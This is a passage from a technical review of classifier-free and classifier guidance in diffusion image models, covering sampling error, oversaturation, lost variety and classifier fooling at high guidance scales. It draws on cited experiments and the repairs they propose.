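Classifier-free guidance needs no particles, but it still tilts the distribution after adding noise. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) works out the consequences for two standard samplers, DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which follows a deterministic path from the initial noise. Without guidance, the two produce the same distribution.

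In their example the base distribution is $N(0,2)$ and the conditional distribution is $N(0,1)$. All the resulting distributions are centred on zero, but their variances differ:

| $w$ | Tilted distribution | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.284 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.222 | 0.133 | 0.008 |

The variance is $2/(w+1)$ for the tilted distribution, $(2 - 2^{2-2w})/(2w-1)$ for DDPM and $2^{1-w}$ for DDIM. At high scales the DDPM variance is about half the tilted one (the paper's text says twice, but its formulas give half), while the DDIM variance shrinks exponentially with $w$. The two samplers agree without guidance because both use the score of the distribution they are passing through. The guided score isn't the score of that distribution, so with guidance the samplers produce different results.

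Bradley and Nakkiran also show what guided DDPM does instead. Langevin dynamics is a sampling method that repeatedly takes a small step along a distribution's score and adds noise, and with enough steps it converges to that distribution. In the limit of small steps, guided DDPM at scale $w$ is equivalent to alternating between two moves:

1. a deterministic denoising step toward the ordinary conditional distribution, as if $w$ were 1;
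2. a Langevin step toward the noised-then-tilted distribution, at scale $2w - 1$.

The proof splits the guided score in half. The score at scale $w$ is the average of the scores at scales 1 and $2w-1$, because the score changes linearly with the scale. At $w = 4$, the second move therefore targets scale 7. This fits the example, where DDPM's variance of 0.284 is closer to the exact tilt's variance at scale 7 (0.25) than at scale 4 (0.400).

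Guidance doesn't always produce the tilted distribution at some other scale, so relabelling the scale can't always correct the mismatch. In their second example, the base distribution has two well-separated clusters, centred at −3 and 3, and the distribution tilted toward one of them is almost the same at every scale from 1 up. Both guided samplers still shift that cluster's mean, and DDIM also makes the cluster lopsided.

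How much this matters for images is less clear. Bradley and Nakkiran say the two samplers seem to behave similarly in practice, but they can't fully explain why. In a simulation with three clusters, the difference shrank when the clusters overlapped more. Their equivalence result applies only to DDPM, although DDIM is more commonly used.

### Classes with a perfect classifier

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest case of sampling error. In its example, one class contains numbers between 1 and 2 and the other contains numbers between −2 and −1. A perfect classifier gives every member of the positive class a probability of exactly 1, so the tilted distribution is the same at every positive scale, as it was for Frans and colleagues' two-valued function of the advantage. Yet guided DDIM concentrates its samples toward 2, the edge furthest from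 the other class. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the probability of landing near that edge approaches 1 exponentially fast as the scale rises, though the samples approach the edge itself only slowly.

This happens because noise makes the classes overlap. A noisy number further from the negative class is more likely to be positive, so guidance pushes samples in that direction, even though all clean positive numbers are equally certain to be positive. Chidambaram and colleagues call the result a drift toward "archetypes". An image model might similarly produce malamutes that are unlike every other dog when the user asked only for malamutes.

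Overlapping classes show the same effect. One example has two normal distributions with variance 1, centred at 1 and −1, and guidance toward the positive one at $w = 5$. The median is 1 under ordinary conditional sampling, about 1.56 under the exact tilt, and about 2.55 when the guided DDIM equation is solved numerically. The gap widens at high scales, where Chidambaram and colleagues prove that nearly all guided samples exceed $\sqrt{w-1}$. At $w = 101$ this bound is 10, while the exact tilt peaks near 2.5.

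Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, studied mixtures of any number of normally distributed classes. They prove that guidance never lowers the probability that a sample belongs to the requested class, compared with an unguided sample from the same starting noise. They also prove that this probability approaches 1 as the scale grows and that, for DDIM, guidance never increases the entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out it is. These results agree with Chidambaram and colleagues' but concern different features of the samples. In the example with two intervals, the class probability is already 1 without guidance, so the distortion appears only in the positions of the samples.

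The result on class probability assumes equal, round classes and, if there are more than two, centres that lie in nearly perpendicular directions. Wu and colleagues show that when three classes have their centres on a line, strong guidance toward the middle class can split it in two. The scale at which the split appears depends on the size of the sampling steps, so the split comes partly from steps that are too large for such strong guidance.

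Their equations also suggest what to expect in high dimensions, where classes may lie far apart. For two classes, the guidance term is proportional to the probability that the noisy sample belongs to the wrong class. When the class centres are far apart, that probability drops to almost zero early in sampling, and so does the guidance term. With DDPM, the noise added afterwards gradually erases the shift that guidance caused early on, and the remaining shift is roughly inversely proportional to the distance between the centres.

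With DDIM, nothing removes the shift. At $w = 5$ the median still ends up about 1.55 beyond the class centre, whether the centres lie at ±1 or ±100. This may be hard to notice in a picture with 10,000 independent coordinates of variance 1, which typically lies about 100 from its class centre. But the shift is always in the direction that separates the classes, so a classifier would detect it. These results assume exact scores and only two classes.

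### When the scores are wrong as well

All the distortions so far occur even with perfect scores, but a trained network has errors, and guidance can magnify them. In the two-interval example, a strongly guided path swings past the edge of the data and then returns. Because the regions outside the data contain almost no noisy training examples, the network's errors there barely affect its training loss. Chidambaram and colleagues construct a case in which a tiny average error stops the path from returning, so the final sample lies outside the data.

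In their theorem, the scale beyond which this can happen grows extremely slowly as the network becomes more accurate. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, cutting the average squared error from one in a thousand to one in a trillion raises that scale by only about 30 percent. This is a worst-case result. It shows that some small error would be ruinous, but not that a typical network makes that error. The damage combines sampling error with extrapolation error. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest choosing the largest scale at which the path does not swing out and come back.

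Guidance can also reduce the effect of network errors. Bradley and Nakkiran trained a small network on a distribution with one dominant cluster, where the learned scores were accurate near that cluster and poor elsewhere. At $w = 3$, samples gathered around the cluster, and the learned model came closer to the ideal sampler than it did without guidance. This may partly explain why moderate guidance improves pictures.

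When guidance uses a separate classifier, the result also depends on that classifier's shape. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) points out that splitting conditional denoising into an unconditional step and a classifier term is only approximate, and that a large scale amplifies the error. In its experiments on simple data, guidance mainly pushed samples away from the classifier's decision boundary, and different classifiers produced entirely different sampling paths. With a linear classifier at a scale of 1, a substantial share of samples ended up in the wrong class. So even $w = 1$ gives correct conditional sampling only if the classifier is correct at every noise level.

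### What guidance provably improves

For general data, Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) prove in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* that classifier-free guidance lowers the average of $1/p(c \mid x)$, the reciprocal of the classifier probability, compared with ordinary conditional sampling. This is weaker than proving that guidance reliably makes samples look more like the requested class.

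This average depends heavily on the worst samples. A sample with a probability of 0.9 contributes 1.1, and one with 0.01 contributes 100. The guarantee is therefore mostly about removing clear failures, and it doesn't imply that the average probability rises. Suppose half the samples have a probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, and guidance changes all of them to 0.4. The average reciprocal falls from 5.6 to 2.5, but the average probability also falls, from 0.5 to 0.4.

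Wu and colleagues' result is stronger because it covers each sample separately, but it applies only to the normal mixtures they study. Neither theorem shows that the output follows the tilted distribution. Both also use the true class probability, so their guarantees don't extend to a classifier that is wrong.

### Aiming at the right distribution

Taking more sampling steps at each noise level can reduce the error. Bradley and Nakkiran tested this on Stable Diffusion XL, an image model, by adding extra Langevin steps after each denoising step. Picture quality tended to improve, sometimes enough to give good results at $w = 1$. The extra steps also strengthened the guidance, because a single Langevin step doesn't fully reach its target. Two samplers run at the same nominal scale may therefore apply different amounts of guidance.

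Another approach is to learn the correction. Jiao and colleagues train a network on data reweighted by the reward and use the difference between its score and the original score as the guidance term. The reweighting happens before the noise is added, which is the order the exact tilt requires. The same term can be used at any scale without retraining, but scales other than 1 bring back the original problem, because multiplying the term by the scale raises an average to a power, while the exact tilt needs an average of powers.

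*Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that uses a single denoising network to sample from a whole family of tilted distributions, with no external guidance or fine-tuning. An ordinary network is accurate only on noisy versions of its training data, but the method needs predictions on other inputs. The paper proposes using symmetries of the problem to train the network so that these unfamiliar inputs are equivalent to ones it has seen. Reducing sampling error this way therefore depends on controlling extrapolation error.

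### Sampling error that looks like Goodhart's law

Part of what looks like Goodhart's law at high scales is sampling error that would occur even with a perfect reward. In the two-interval and quadratic-reward examples, this error can occur even when the guiding model is correct, so a better model would not help.

Dandapanthula and Boffi go further and attribute reward hacking to the particle approximation. That is true under their definition of reward hacking, which is pursuing the reward at the expense of fidelity to the base model. But losing fidelity may do no harm if the reward is all the user cares about. At $w = 1$ in the first table, the faulty sampler gets an expected reward of −0.19, compared with −1.33 for the exact tilt. Its narrow output is a problem only if the user also wanted the base model's variety or realism, which the reward doesn't measure.

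A falling proxy is good evidence of sampling error, and so is a large difference between DDPM and DDIM at the same scale, if both use fine steps and the same network. The sampler can still be inaccurate when the proxy keeps rising. One-particle guidance, for example, raises the reward at low scales but shrinks the variance too much.

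## Why do images become oversaturated and alike at high scales?

Strong guidance pushes the sampler's intermediate predictions beyond anything in the training data, which produces glaring colour and contrast. Early in sampling, it also pushes every sample in much the same direction, so the finished images look alike. Researchers can remove much of the saturation without losing the match to the label or prompt, which suggests that much of it comes from the sampler and the network rather than from the goal. They have recovered only some of the lost variety.

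### The measured trade

Besides FID and Inception Score, the early experiments used precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the region where real pictures lie, so it measures realism. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the region where generated pictures lie, so it measures variety. Dhariwal and Nichol reported all four for a class-conditional model of 256-pixel ImageNet pictures. With their classifier scales converted to $w$:

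| $w$ | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.94 | 101 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 4.59 | 187 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 11 | 9.11 | 284 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Precision and Inception Score rise all the way, recall falls by half, and FID is best in the middle.

Dhariwal and Nichol raised the classifier scale above 1, the value that follows from Bayes' rule, because 1 worked poorly in their first experiments with an unconditional model. At that scale, the classifier gave the requested class a probability of around 50 percent, but the images didn't look like that class, and FID worsened from 26.2 without guidance to 33.0. At a scale of 10, the classifier's probabilities came close to 100 percent and FID improved to 12.0.

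Classifier-free guidance turned out to be less forgiving. On 64-pixel pictures, Ho and Salimans got their best FID, 1.55, at $w = 1.1$. It was 12.6 at $w = 2$ and 26.2 at $w = 5$, while Inception Score climbed from 66 to 170 to 260. (Their text describes FID as decreasing over this range, but their tables show it rising.)

Images lose variety at high guidance scales even when the classifier has been trained to withstand adversarial examples, so weaknesses in the classifier probably explain little of the loss. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compared such a robust classifier with an ordinary one. As the classifier scale rose from 0 to 4, recall, a measure of variety, fell from 0.65 to 0.37 with the ordinary classifier and to 0.39 with the robust one.

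### Why FID is best at a moderate scale

FID runs each picture through the Inception network, fits a normal distribution to the resulting features, and measures how far the fit for generated pictures lies from the fit for real ones. For a single feature with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the distance is

$$(m - m_{\text{real}})^2 + (s - s_{\text{real}})^2$$

Suppose the feature measures how clearly a picture shows its class, and real pictures have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An unguided model that makes many muddled pictures might have mean −0.6 and standard deviation 1.1, for a distance of 0.37. Moderate guidance might bring these to −0.1 and 0.9, for a distance of 0.02. Strong guidance might bring them to 0.8 and 0.4, for a distance of 1.00, because the pictures are clearer than real ones and too similar to one another.

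If the network were perfect, though, the minimum would be at $w = 1$, because ordinary conditional sampling would already match the real pictures and more guidance could only make the match worse. A minimum above 1 therefore means that guidance is correcting errors in the model. Past the minimum, increasing $w$ adds more error than it removes.

The best scales fit this reading fairly well. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2024) reports the lowest FID at $w = 1.4$ for a model with 280 million parameters and at $w = 1.2$ for one with 1.5 billion, which presumably has fewer faults to repair. The optimum also depends on which image network supplies the features used to compute the distance. With features from DINOv2, the best scales rose to 1.9 and 1.7. A third architecture, in *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image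 Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (2024), had its lowest FID near 1.3.

Coarse sampling steps don't explain why FID rises past its minimum. When Ho and Salimans increased the number of steps from 128 to 1,024, FID at $w = 1.3$ improved from 3.04 to 2.43, but at $w = 5$ it only fell from 21.55 to 21.45.

### Predictions that leave the training range

At each step, a diffusion model implicitly predicts the finished picture, and the sampler uses that prediction to make a slightly less noisy image. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022), which introduced Google's image model Imagen, traced saturation to these predictions. Pixel values in the training data lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the network predicts 0.6 for one pixel without the prompt and 0.8 with it. At $w = 8$, the guided prediction is $0.6 + 8 \times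 0.2 = 2.2$, a brightness that no training picture contains.

The sampler then mixes this value into the next noisy picture. The network was not trained on noisy pictures like that, so its next prediction is less reliable, and guidance exaggerates that prediction too. Saharia and colleagues found that this loop produces unnatural pictures and sometimes diverges. In the terms used here, a sampling rule creates the bad input and extrapolation error makes it worse.

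One repair, static thresholding, clips every predicted pixel to the range from −1 to 1. Another, dynamic thresholding, first sets a number $s$ to a chosen percentile of the absolute pixel values in the prediction. If $s$ is above 1, dynamic thresholding clips the pixels to the range from $-s$ to $s$ and divides them all by $s$. Suppose three pixels have predicted values of 2.2, 1.0 and 0.4, and $s = 2$. Static thresholding gives 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4, so the detail between the first two is lost. Dynamic thresholding gives 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, so all three values stay different.

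Static thresholding prevented the blank images that very strong guidance otherwise produced, so values leaving the allowed range explain the worst failures. But images still became oversaturated and lost detail as the scale rose further. Keeping values within the range isn't enough if guidance keeps pushing them to its limits. Saharia and colleagues report that dynamic thresholding improved both realism and the match to the prompt, especially at very high scales. Even so, the settings behind Imagen's headline FID included a scale of only 1.35 for the base model, and 8.0 for the models that enlarge its output.

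### The part of the update that raises contrast

Many later models, including the Stable Diffusion family, run the diffusion process on a compressed representation of the picture, called a latent, which has no fixed range to clip to. They saturate too. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, offer an explanation that covers both kinds. Let $D_c$ be the predicted clean picture given the label, and $\Delta$ the difference between that and the prediction without the label. The guided prediction is

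$$D_c + (w-1)\,\Delta$$

We can split $\Delta$ into a part parallel to $D_c$ and a part orthogonal to it. The parallel part is just a multiple of the prediction. If it points the same way as $D_c$, adding it multiplies the whole picture by

$$1 + (w-1)\,\frac{\|\Delta_\parallel\|}{\|D_c\|}$$

which acts like turning up the contrast on a television. If the parallel part is 5 percent as long as the prediction, the factor is 1.15 at $w = 4$ and 1.7 at $w = 15$. Dynamic thresholding works partly because dividing by $s$ undoes this multiplication.

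Sadat and colleagues tested the two parts separately. The parallel part alone made the pictures more saturated and hardly changed their quality, while the orthogonal part alone improved quality without the saturation. They show this on example pictures and then measure a full method, adaptive projected guidance, which removes the parallel part, shortens any update that exceeds a set length, and subtracts a fraction of the earlier updates so that they don't accumulate.

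Their saturation score is the average of the saturation channel over all pixels. On Stable Diffusion XL at $w = 15$, the method cut saturation from 0.28 to 0.18 and FID from 26.3 to 25.4. On EDM2-S, the 280-million-parameter ImageNet model that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also used, it cut saturation at $w = 4$ from 0.46 to 0.33 and FID from 10.42 to 6.49, while precision stayed at 0.85.

The parallel part probably doesn't explain all of the oversaturation. On EDM2-S, using the other two changes without projection gave a saturation of 0.37, so those two alone achieved more than two thirds of the reduction. This doesn't refute the explanation, because shortening an update also shortens its parallel part. When Sadat and colleagues removed the three changes one at a time, removing projection still made the largest difference.

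Projected guidance matched the requested class or text almost as well as plain guidance, so a malamute can be recognizable without being oversaturated. An image classifier recognized the requested class in 97 percent of pictures with plain guidance and 96 percent with projected guidance. For Stable Diffusion, the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture fits its text, was 0.31 with both methods.

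That is not quite proof that the objective is innocent. Classifier-free guidance favours whatever sets a class apart, and a very yellow picture may be strong evidence of a goldfinch. Exact samples from the tilted distribution might then be somewhat more vivid than photographs. (With a preference model that rewards saturated colour, the objective would plainly be at fault.)

A simulation by Sadat and colleagues gives cleaner evidence that the sampler is at fault. They used two normal clusters in 500 dimensions, centred at −2 and 2 in every coordinate, and computed the scores exactly instead of using a network. Strong guidance shifted the samples away from the chosen cluster's centre, as in Bradley and Nakkiran's example with two distant clusters. Exact tilting would not cause this shift. The samples also covered less of the cluster. Projected guidance removed the shift and improved the coverage.

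### Colour that accumulates

Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, argue that oversaturation comes from the low-frequency part of the signal, which carries broad areas of colour and brightness rather than edges and texture. In their account, small corrections add up when they keep the same sign. For example, a correction of 0.01 to a patch of sky at each of 20 steps adds 0.2 at $w = 1$ and 3.0 at $w = 15$, while a correction that alternates between 0.03 and −0.03 adds nothing at any scale.

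Song and Lai removed the high-frequency part during sampling, and the pictures were still oversaturated. They then set the low-frequency signal to zero in places where it changed little from one step to the next, and this reduced the oversaturation. Doing the same where it changed a lot didn't help and could ruin the picture. The evidence from all three tests is example pictures, and Song and Lai call accumulation only a possible root cause.

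Their repair halves the low-frequency guidance wherever the change between steps is below the mean plus one standard deviation. They estimate that this covers two thirds of the picture, though for a normal distribution it would be 84 percent. Either way, the repair comes close to using half the scale for broad colour, and the results look like that. Average saturation with the repair at $w = 10$ was within 0.02 of plain guidance at $w = 5$ on all four text-to-image models they tested:

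| Model | Saturation, plain, $w=5$ | Saturation, repaired, $w=10$ | FID, plain, $w=5$ | FID, repaired, $w=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 37.5 | 34.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.31 | 0.31 | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 37.6 | 32.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 32.8 | 30.0 |

The repair improves FID in every row, but the results don't show that slowly changing regions cause the saturation. When Song and Lai applied the repair to Stable Diffusion 3 only where the signal changed least, which is where they locate the problem, saturation at $w = 10$ stayed at 0.44, the same as with plain guidance. Their formula also varies the strength of the repair with the size of the region, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the repair is applied. This leaves the more modest claim that strong guidance of broad colour, rather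 than detail, drives saturation.

They also tested projected guidance on Stable Diffusion XL at $w = 15$ and found a much smaller benefit than Sadat and colleagues had, with saturation falling only from 0.39 to 0.36. Their FID for plain guidance was 113, against 26 in the earlier experiment, so the two set-ups must have differed a lot. Average saturation is also a crude measure, since Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.37 with no prompt and 0.35 at $w = 10$.

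### Why the early steps do the most harm

At the start of sampling, the noisy picture contains almost no information, so the best prediction of the finished picture is close to the average of all training pictures, or to the average of the class if a label is given. Guidance extrapolates from the overall average through the class average. *Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) computed these extrapolated averages for the goldfinch class of ImageNet. If the yellowness of some region averages 0.1 over all pictures and 0.25 over goldfinches, the target at $w = 8$ is $0.1 + 8 \times 0.15 = 1.3$.

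Early in sampling, guidance pushes samples toward a target that resembles no real picture and hardly depends on the starting noise. This drives colours out of range and makes the images for a prompt look alike. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe the result as a handful of "template images" per prompt. In the middle of sampling, guidance steers each sample toward particular features, which gives crisp detail. Near the end, the predictions with and without the prompt nearly agree, so guidance has little difference to amplify.

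They demonstrated the early damage in one dimension with exact denoisers, so network error could not have caused it. The conditional distribution had two peaks, and guidance at $w = 6$ throughout sampling pushed the paths far outside the data early on, leaving almost no samples at one of them. Switching guidance off at high noise brought that peak back, while switching it off at low noise changed little.

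The remedy for real models is to guide only at intermediate noise levels. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, guiding 6 of the 32 steps at $w = 2.0$ gave the best FID, 1.40, compared with 1.81 for the best setting of ordinary guidance. The improvement came mainly from higher recall, and precision was nearly unchanged. On Stable Diffusion XL, raising the scale within the interval sharpened the details without changing the palette or composition. I think this is the best evidence on timing, because it shows that whether a given scale harms colour can depend on when it is applied. The damping schedule for reward guidance likewise starts weak and strengthens later.

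Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried switching guidance on or off at individual steps. This consistently underestimated the harm, so they concluded that the harm builds up over consecutive steps, as would be expected if each exaggerated prediction spoils the input to the next.

Their main comparison lets each method use its own best scale. Sadat and colleagues compared the repairs on EDM2-S at the same scale, $w = 4$:

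| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.42 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Limited interval | 7.49 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Projected | 6.49 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Both | 5.29 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Each repair was designed to fix either oversaturation or the lack of variety, but it reduces both, so the two problems share much of their cause. They don't share all of it, because adding the interval to projected guidance improves recall further without changing saturation.

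### Guiding with a weaker copy

Classifier-free guidance pushes the image toward the label and corrects the model's mistakes together. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) separates these effects with autoguidance. The guiding network is a worse version of the main network, smaller or less trained, and receives the same label. Sampling extrapolates from the guiding network's prediction past the main network's.

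Guiding with a weak copy of the model works if the copy makes the same mistakes as the strong model, only larger. Suppose the right value for a pixel is 0.50, the strong model predicts 0.52 and the weak one predicts 0.54. At $w = 2$ the guided prediction is $0.54 + 2 \times (0.52 - 0.54) = 0.50$, which is correct. At $w = 5$ it is 0.44, which is further off than the strong model's 0.52.

To test the idea, the researchers damaged a good model and guided it with a more heavily damaged version. With one kind of damage, the best result was an FID of 2.55 at $w = 2.25$. With another it was 2.56 at $w = 2.00$, even though the guiding network alone scored 9.73. Both matched the FID of the undamaged model. Since FID penalizes lost variety, guidance can evidently correct a model's mistakes without making its pictures alike. The researchers acknowledge that real models don't have such tidy damage,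 however, so the test was a favourable one.

*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports that autoguidance still produces oversaturated samples above about $w = 2$, and measures the parallel part at 50 to 60 percent of the length of the update. Removing that part allowed scales of 2.5 to 3. Both predictions receive the same label in autoguidance, so extrapolating between two predictions is enough to saturate the colours, even without an excessive push toward the label.

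### What remains in newer models

Most recent image generators use flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion in which the network predicts the direction from noise to picture. The guidance formula is the same, and high scales cause similar problems. In *Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance*, moderate scales improved the match to the class, but very large ones oversaturated the goldfinch images. With 20 steps at $w = 2$, dropping guidance after step 12 or 16 gave nearly the same FID as keeping it to the end, while dropping it after step 6 gave a noticeably worse FID. These results are for ImageNet classes at 256 pixels, and the largest commercial text-to-image systems may behave differently.

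For text prompts, Song and Lai's measurements on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a flow-matching model, show how much the repairs leave behind. At $w = 15$:

| Guidance | FID | CLIP score | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 45.4 | 17.04 | 0.48 |
| Projected | 34.6 | 16.75 | 0.47 |
| Low-frequency repair | 33.9 | 16.84 | 0.44 |

Both repairs bring FID back close to its value at moderate scales, but the colours remain almost as saturated and the images match the prompt slightly less well. The objective may therefore have contributed to the saturation on this model.

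The loss of variety is harder to fix than the oversaturation. Song and Lai also tested SiT, a flow-matching model of ImageNet classes. With plain guidance, recall fell from 0.71 at $w = 3$ to 0.54 at $w = 7$ and 0.44 at $w = 10$. The low-frequency repair slowed the decline in recall, which went from 0.72 to 0.68 to 0.60, but FID still rose from 6.9 to 26.8. Exact tilting would probably reduce variety too, but no one knows how much of the drop from 0.72 to 0.60 it accounts for.

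## When does guidance fool the models that guide or judge it?

Guidance fools a model when it raises the model's score without improving what the score should measure. The guiding model is most vulnerable when it was trained only on clean pictures. Judges that take no part in sampling can be fooled too. Some widely used preference models, which predict how people would rate a picture, give higher scores as the guidance scale rises, even when the pictures look worse. The sampler doesn't follow these judges' gradients, but developers use the judges' scores to choose scales and methods, so errors in the scores still affect the pictures.

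### How guidance resembles an attack

To make an adversarial example, an attacker computes the gradient of a classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, takes a small step that raises the loss, trims the total change to a permitted size, and repeats. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* uses an attack with at most seven steps and a total change of about 0.002 per colour value.

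Such small changes can work because they add up over many pixels. Suppose a classifier's logit, its raw score for a class before conversion to a probability, is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every pixel by 0.05 in the direction of its weight raises the logit by 5, which can raise a probability from 50 percent to 99 percent. If the direction of each shift were random, the logit would typically change by only 0.05.

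Guidance doesn't limit the total change to the picture, but the denoising steps pull it back toward what the base model produces. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels looks much like noise, so denoising should remove some of it, though it should remove less as the guidance scale rises.

Ho and Salimans also worried that classifier guidance might improve FID and Inception Score without improving the pictures. Both scores rely on a classifier, and pictures that exploit one classifier may exploit another. Their own method uses no classifier gradient and produces a similar trade-off between the two scores, so exploiting a classifier isn't necessary for such gains. It could still account for part of the gains from classifier guidance.

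### Does a low loss guarantee a useful gradient?

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* gives a more specific reason for distrusting an ordinary classifier, adapted from a 2020 proof by Srinivas and Fleuret. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to all of a classifier's logits $h_1(x), \dots, h_C(x)$ leaves its predictions and its loss on every picture unchanged, but changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g$, which can be anything. The paper concludes that the gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting the training loss.

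That is correct for the logits, but classifier guidance follows the gradient of the log-probability, as the paper's own description of the method says. With the shift included, the log-probability is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = h_y(x) + g(x) - \log \sum_j e^{h_j(x) + g(x)} = h_y(x) - \log \sum_j e^{h_j(x)}$$

The shift cancels, so the gradient is the same as before. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 88 percent, and so do logits of 7 and 5. The proof is a good reason not to guide with a raw logit, but it doesn't show a fault in the gradient that classifier guidance uses.

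Training measures a classifier's loss at a limited number of pictures, and two classifiers with nearly equal losses there can have very different slopes. For example, adding the ripple $0.01 \sin(1000x)$ to a log-probability changes its value by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10. The ripple would alter the path of a sampler that follows the gradient, while barely changing the classifier's accuracy.

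Training on noisy pictures makes such ripples less likely because it favours functions that vary smoothly over the scale of the noise. Averaging this ripple over normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 shrinks it by a factor of $e^{50}$. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked pictures, addresses the problem more directly because the attack follows the classifier's own gradient, so a misleading gradient tends to raise the training loss.

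### Training the classifier to resist noise or attack

In this research, "robust" can mean robust to noise or to adversarial attacks. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, both classifiers learn from noisy pictures, and the robust one also undergoes adversarial training. For each noisy training picture, an attack alters the pixels until the classifier errs, and the classifier then learns the correct label for the altered picture.

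The robust classifier did slightly better than the ordinary one. On 128-pixel ImageNet pictures, FID was 5.91 without a classifier, 2.97 with the ordinary one and 2.85 with the robust one. Human raters saw 200 pairs of pictures and chose the one in each pair that looked more realistic and better fitted its label. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4 percent favoured the robust classifier, 32.4 percent favoured the ordinary one, and the rest expressed no preference.

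Each classifier ran at its own best scale, $w = 2$ for the robust one and $w = 1.5$ for the ordinary one in the convention used here. Stronger guidance usually gives clearer pictures, so the difference in scale may explain some of the raters' preference. With both at $w = 2$, the robust classifier still had slightly better precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53). Adversarial gradients therefore probably do some harm in ordinary classifier guidance, but they aren't its main problem.

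The difference is much larger when the ordinary classifier has never been trained on noise. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) use "robust" for a classifier trained on noisy pictures, without any attacks. They generated small pictures of four kinds of sports ball on a white background. The classifier trained on clean pictures was right 99 percent of the time on clean pictures but only 27 percent on noisy ones, little better than guessing. Its gradients at neighbouring sampling steps were almost at right angles, as random directions in a high-dimensional space would be.

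They tried two repairs. One applies the classifier to the diffusion model's prediction of the finished picture instead of to the noisy picture, so that the classifier's input looks more like its training data. The other uses Adam, a standard optimization method, to keep a running average of the gradient and rescale it by its recent size.

| Repair | Accuracy, clean-trained | FID, clean-trained | Accuracy, noise-trained | FID, noise-trained |
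|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 126.5 | 97% | 26.6 |
| Denoised prediction | 39% | 103.3 | 81% | 38.1 |
| Adam | 16% | 127.5 | 92% | 26.6 |
| Both | 86% | 24.3 | 78% | 34.5 |

Adam alone made the clean-trained classifier's gradient steadier but didn't help, because the gradient still carried no information about the class. Both repairs together made that classifier usable, but they worsened results for the noise-trained classifier, whose gradients were already informative.

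Accuracy here is the share of finished pictures that the guiding classifier assigns to the target class, so it measures success on the proxy. Adversarial examples would raise this figure even though the pictures were still wrong. Guidance from the unrepaired classifier did not raise it, so the failure came from extrapolation error and not from pictures that fooled the classifier. Each setting produced only 64 pictures, so the FID difference between the repaired classifier (24.3) and the noise-trained one (26.6) means little.

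Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, repeated the work with about 50,000 pictures per setting. They replaced Adam with a simpler moving average, in which each step's guidance is 99 percent of the previous average plus 1 percent of the new gradient. They also measured FID against real pictures of the target class only. On the sports balls, this class FID fell from 155.2 without guidance to 18.5 with the repaired clean-trained classifier. On photographs of faces, the same set-up reached 13.9, the best class FID of any they tried, including the noise-trained classifier.

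Besides steadying the gradient, the moving average weakens guidance early in sampling, which may be why it helps. It starts at zero, so it applies only 1 percent of the gradient at the first step and about 63 percent of a constant gradient after 100 of the 400 steps. Vaeth and colleagues deliberately left this bias toward zero in place because the earliest gradients are unreliable. Similar schedules that weaken early guidance help even without a separate classifier.

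Their results on faces also look like overoptimization. As the scale rose, the guiding classifier assigned nearly all the pictures to the target class. Class FID improved at first and then worsened, with the turning point at a scale of about 40 for the noise-trained classifier. This turning point was not visible in the classifier's own accuracy. Lost variety within the class could explain some of the later worsening in FID.

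In a further test on larger photographs, guidance toward the class "female" brought the guiding classifier's accuracy above 99 percent, although Vaeth and colleagues describe the male faces as only slightly altered. Class FID improved by 7.5, so the images did move closer to the target class overall, but the classifier may have labeled some faces female that a person would not.

### Low loss and the wrong picture

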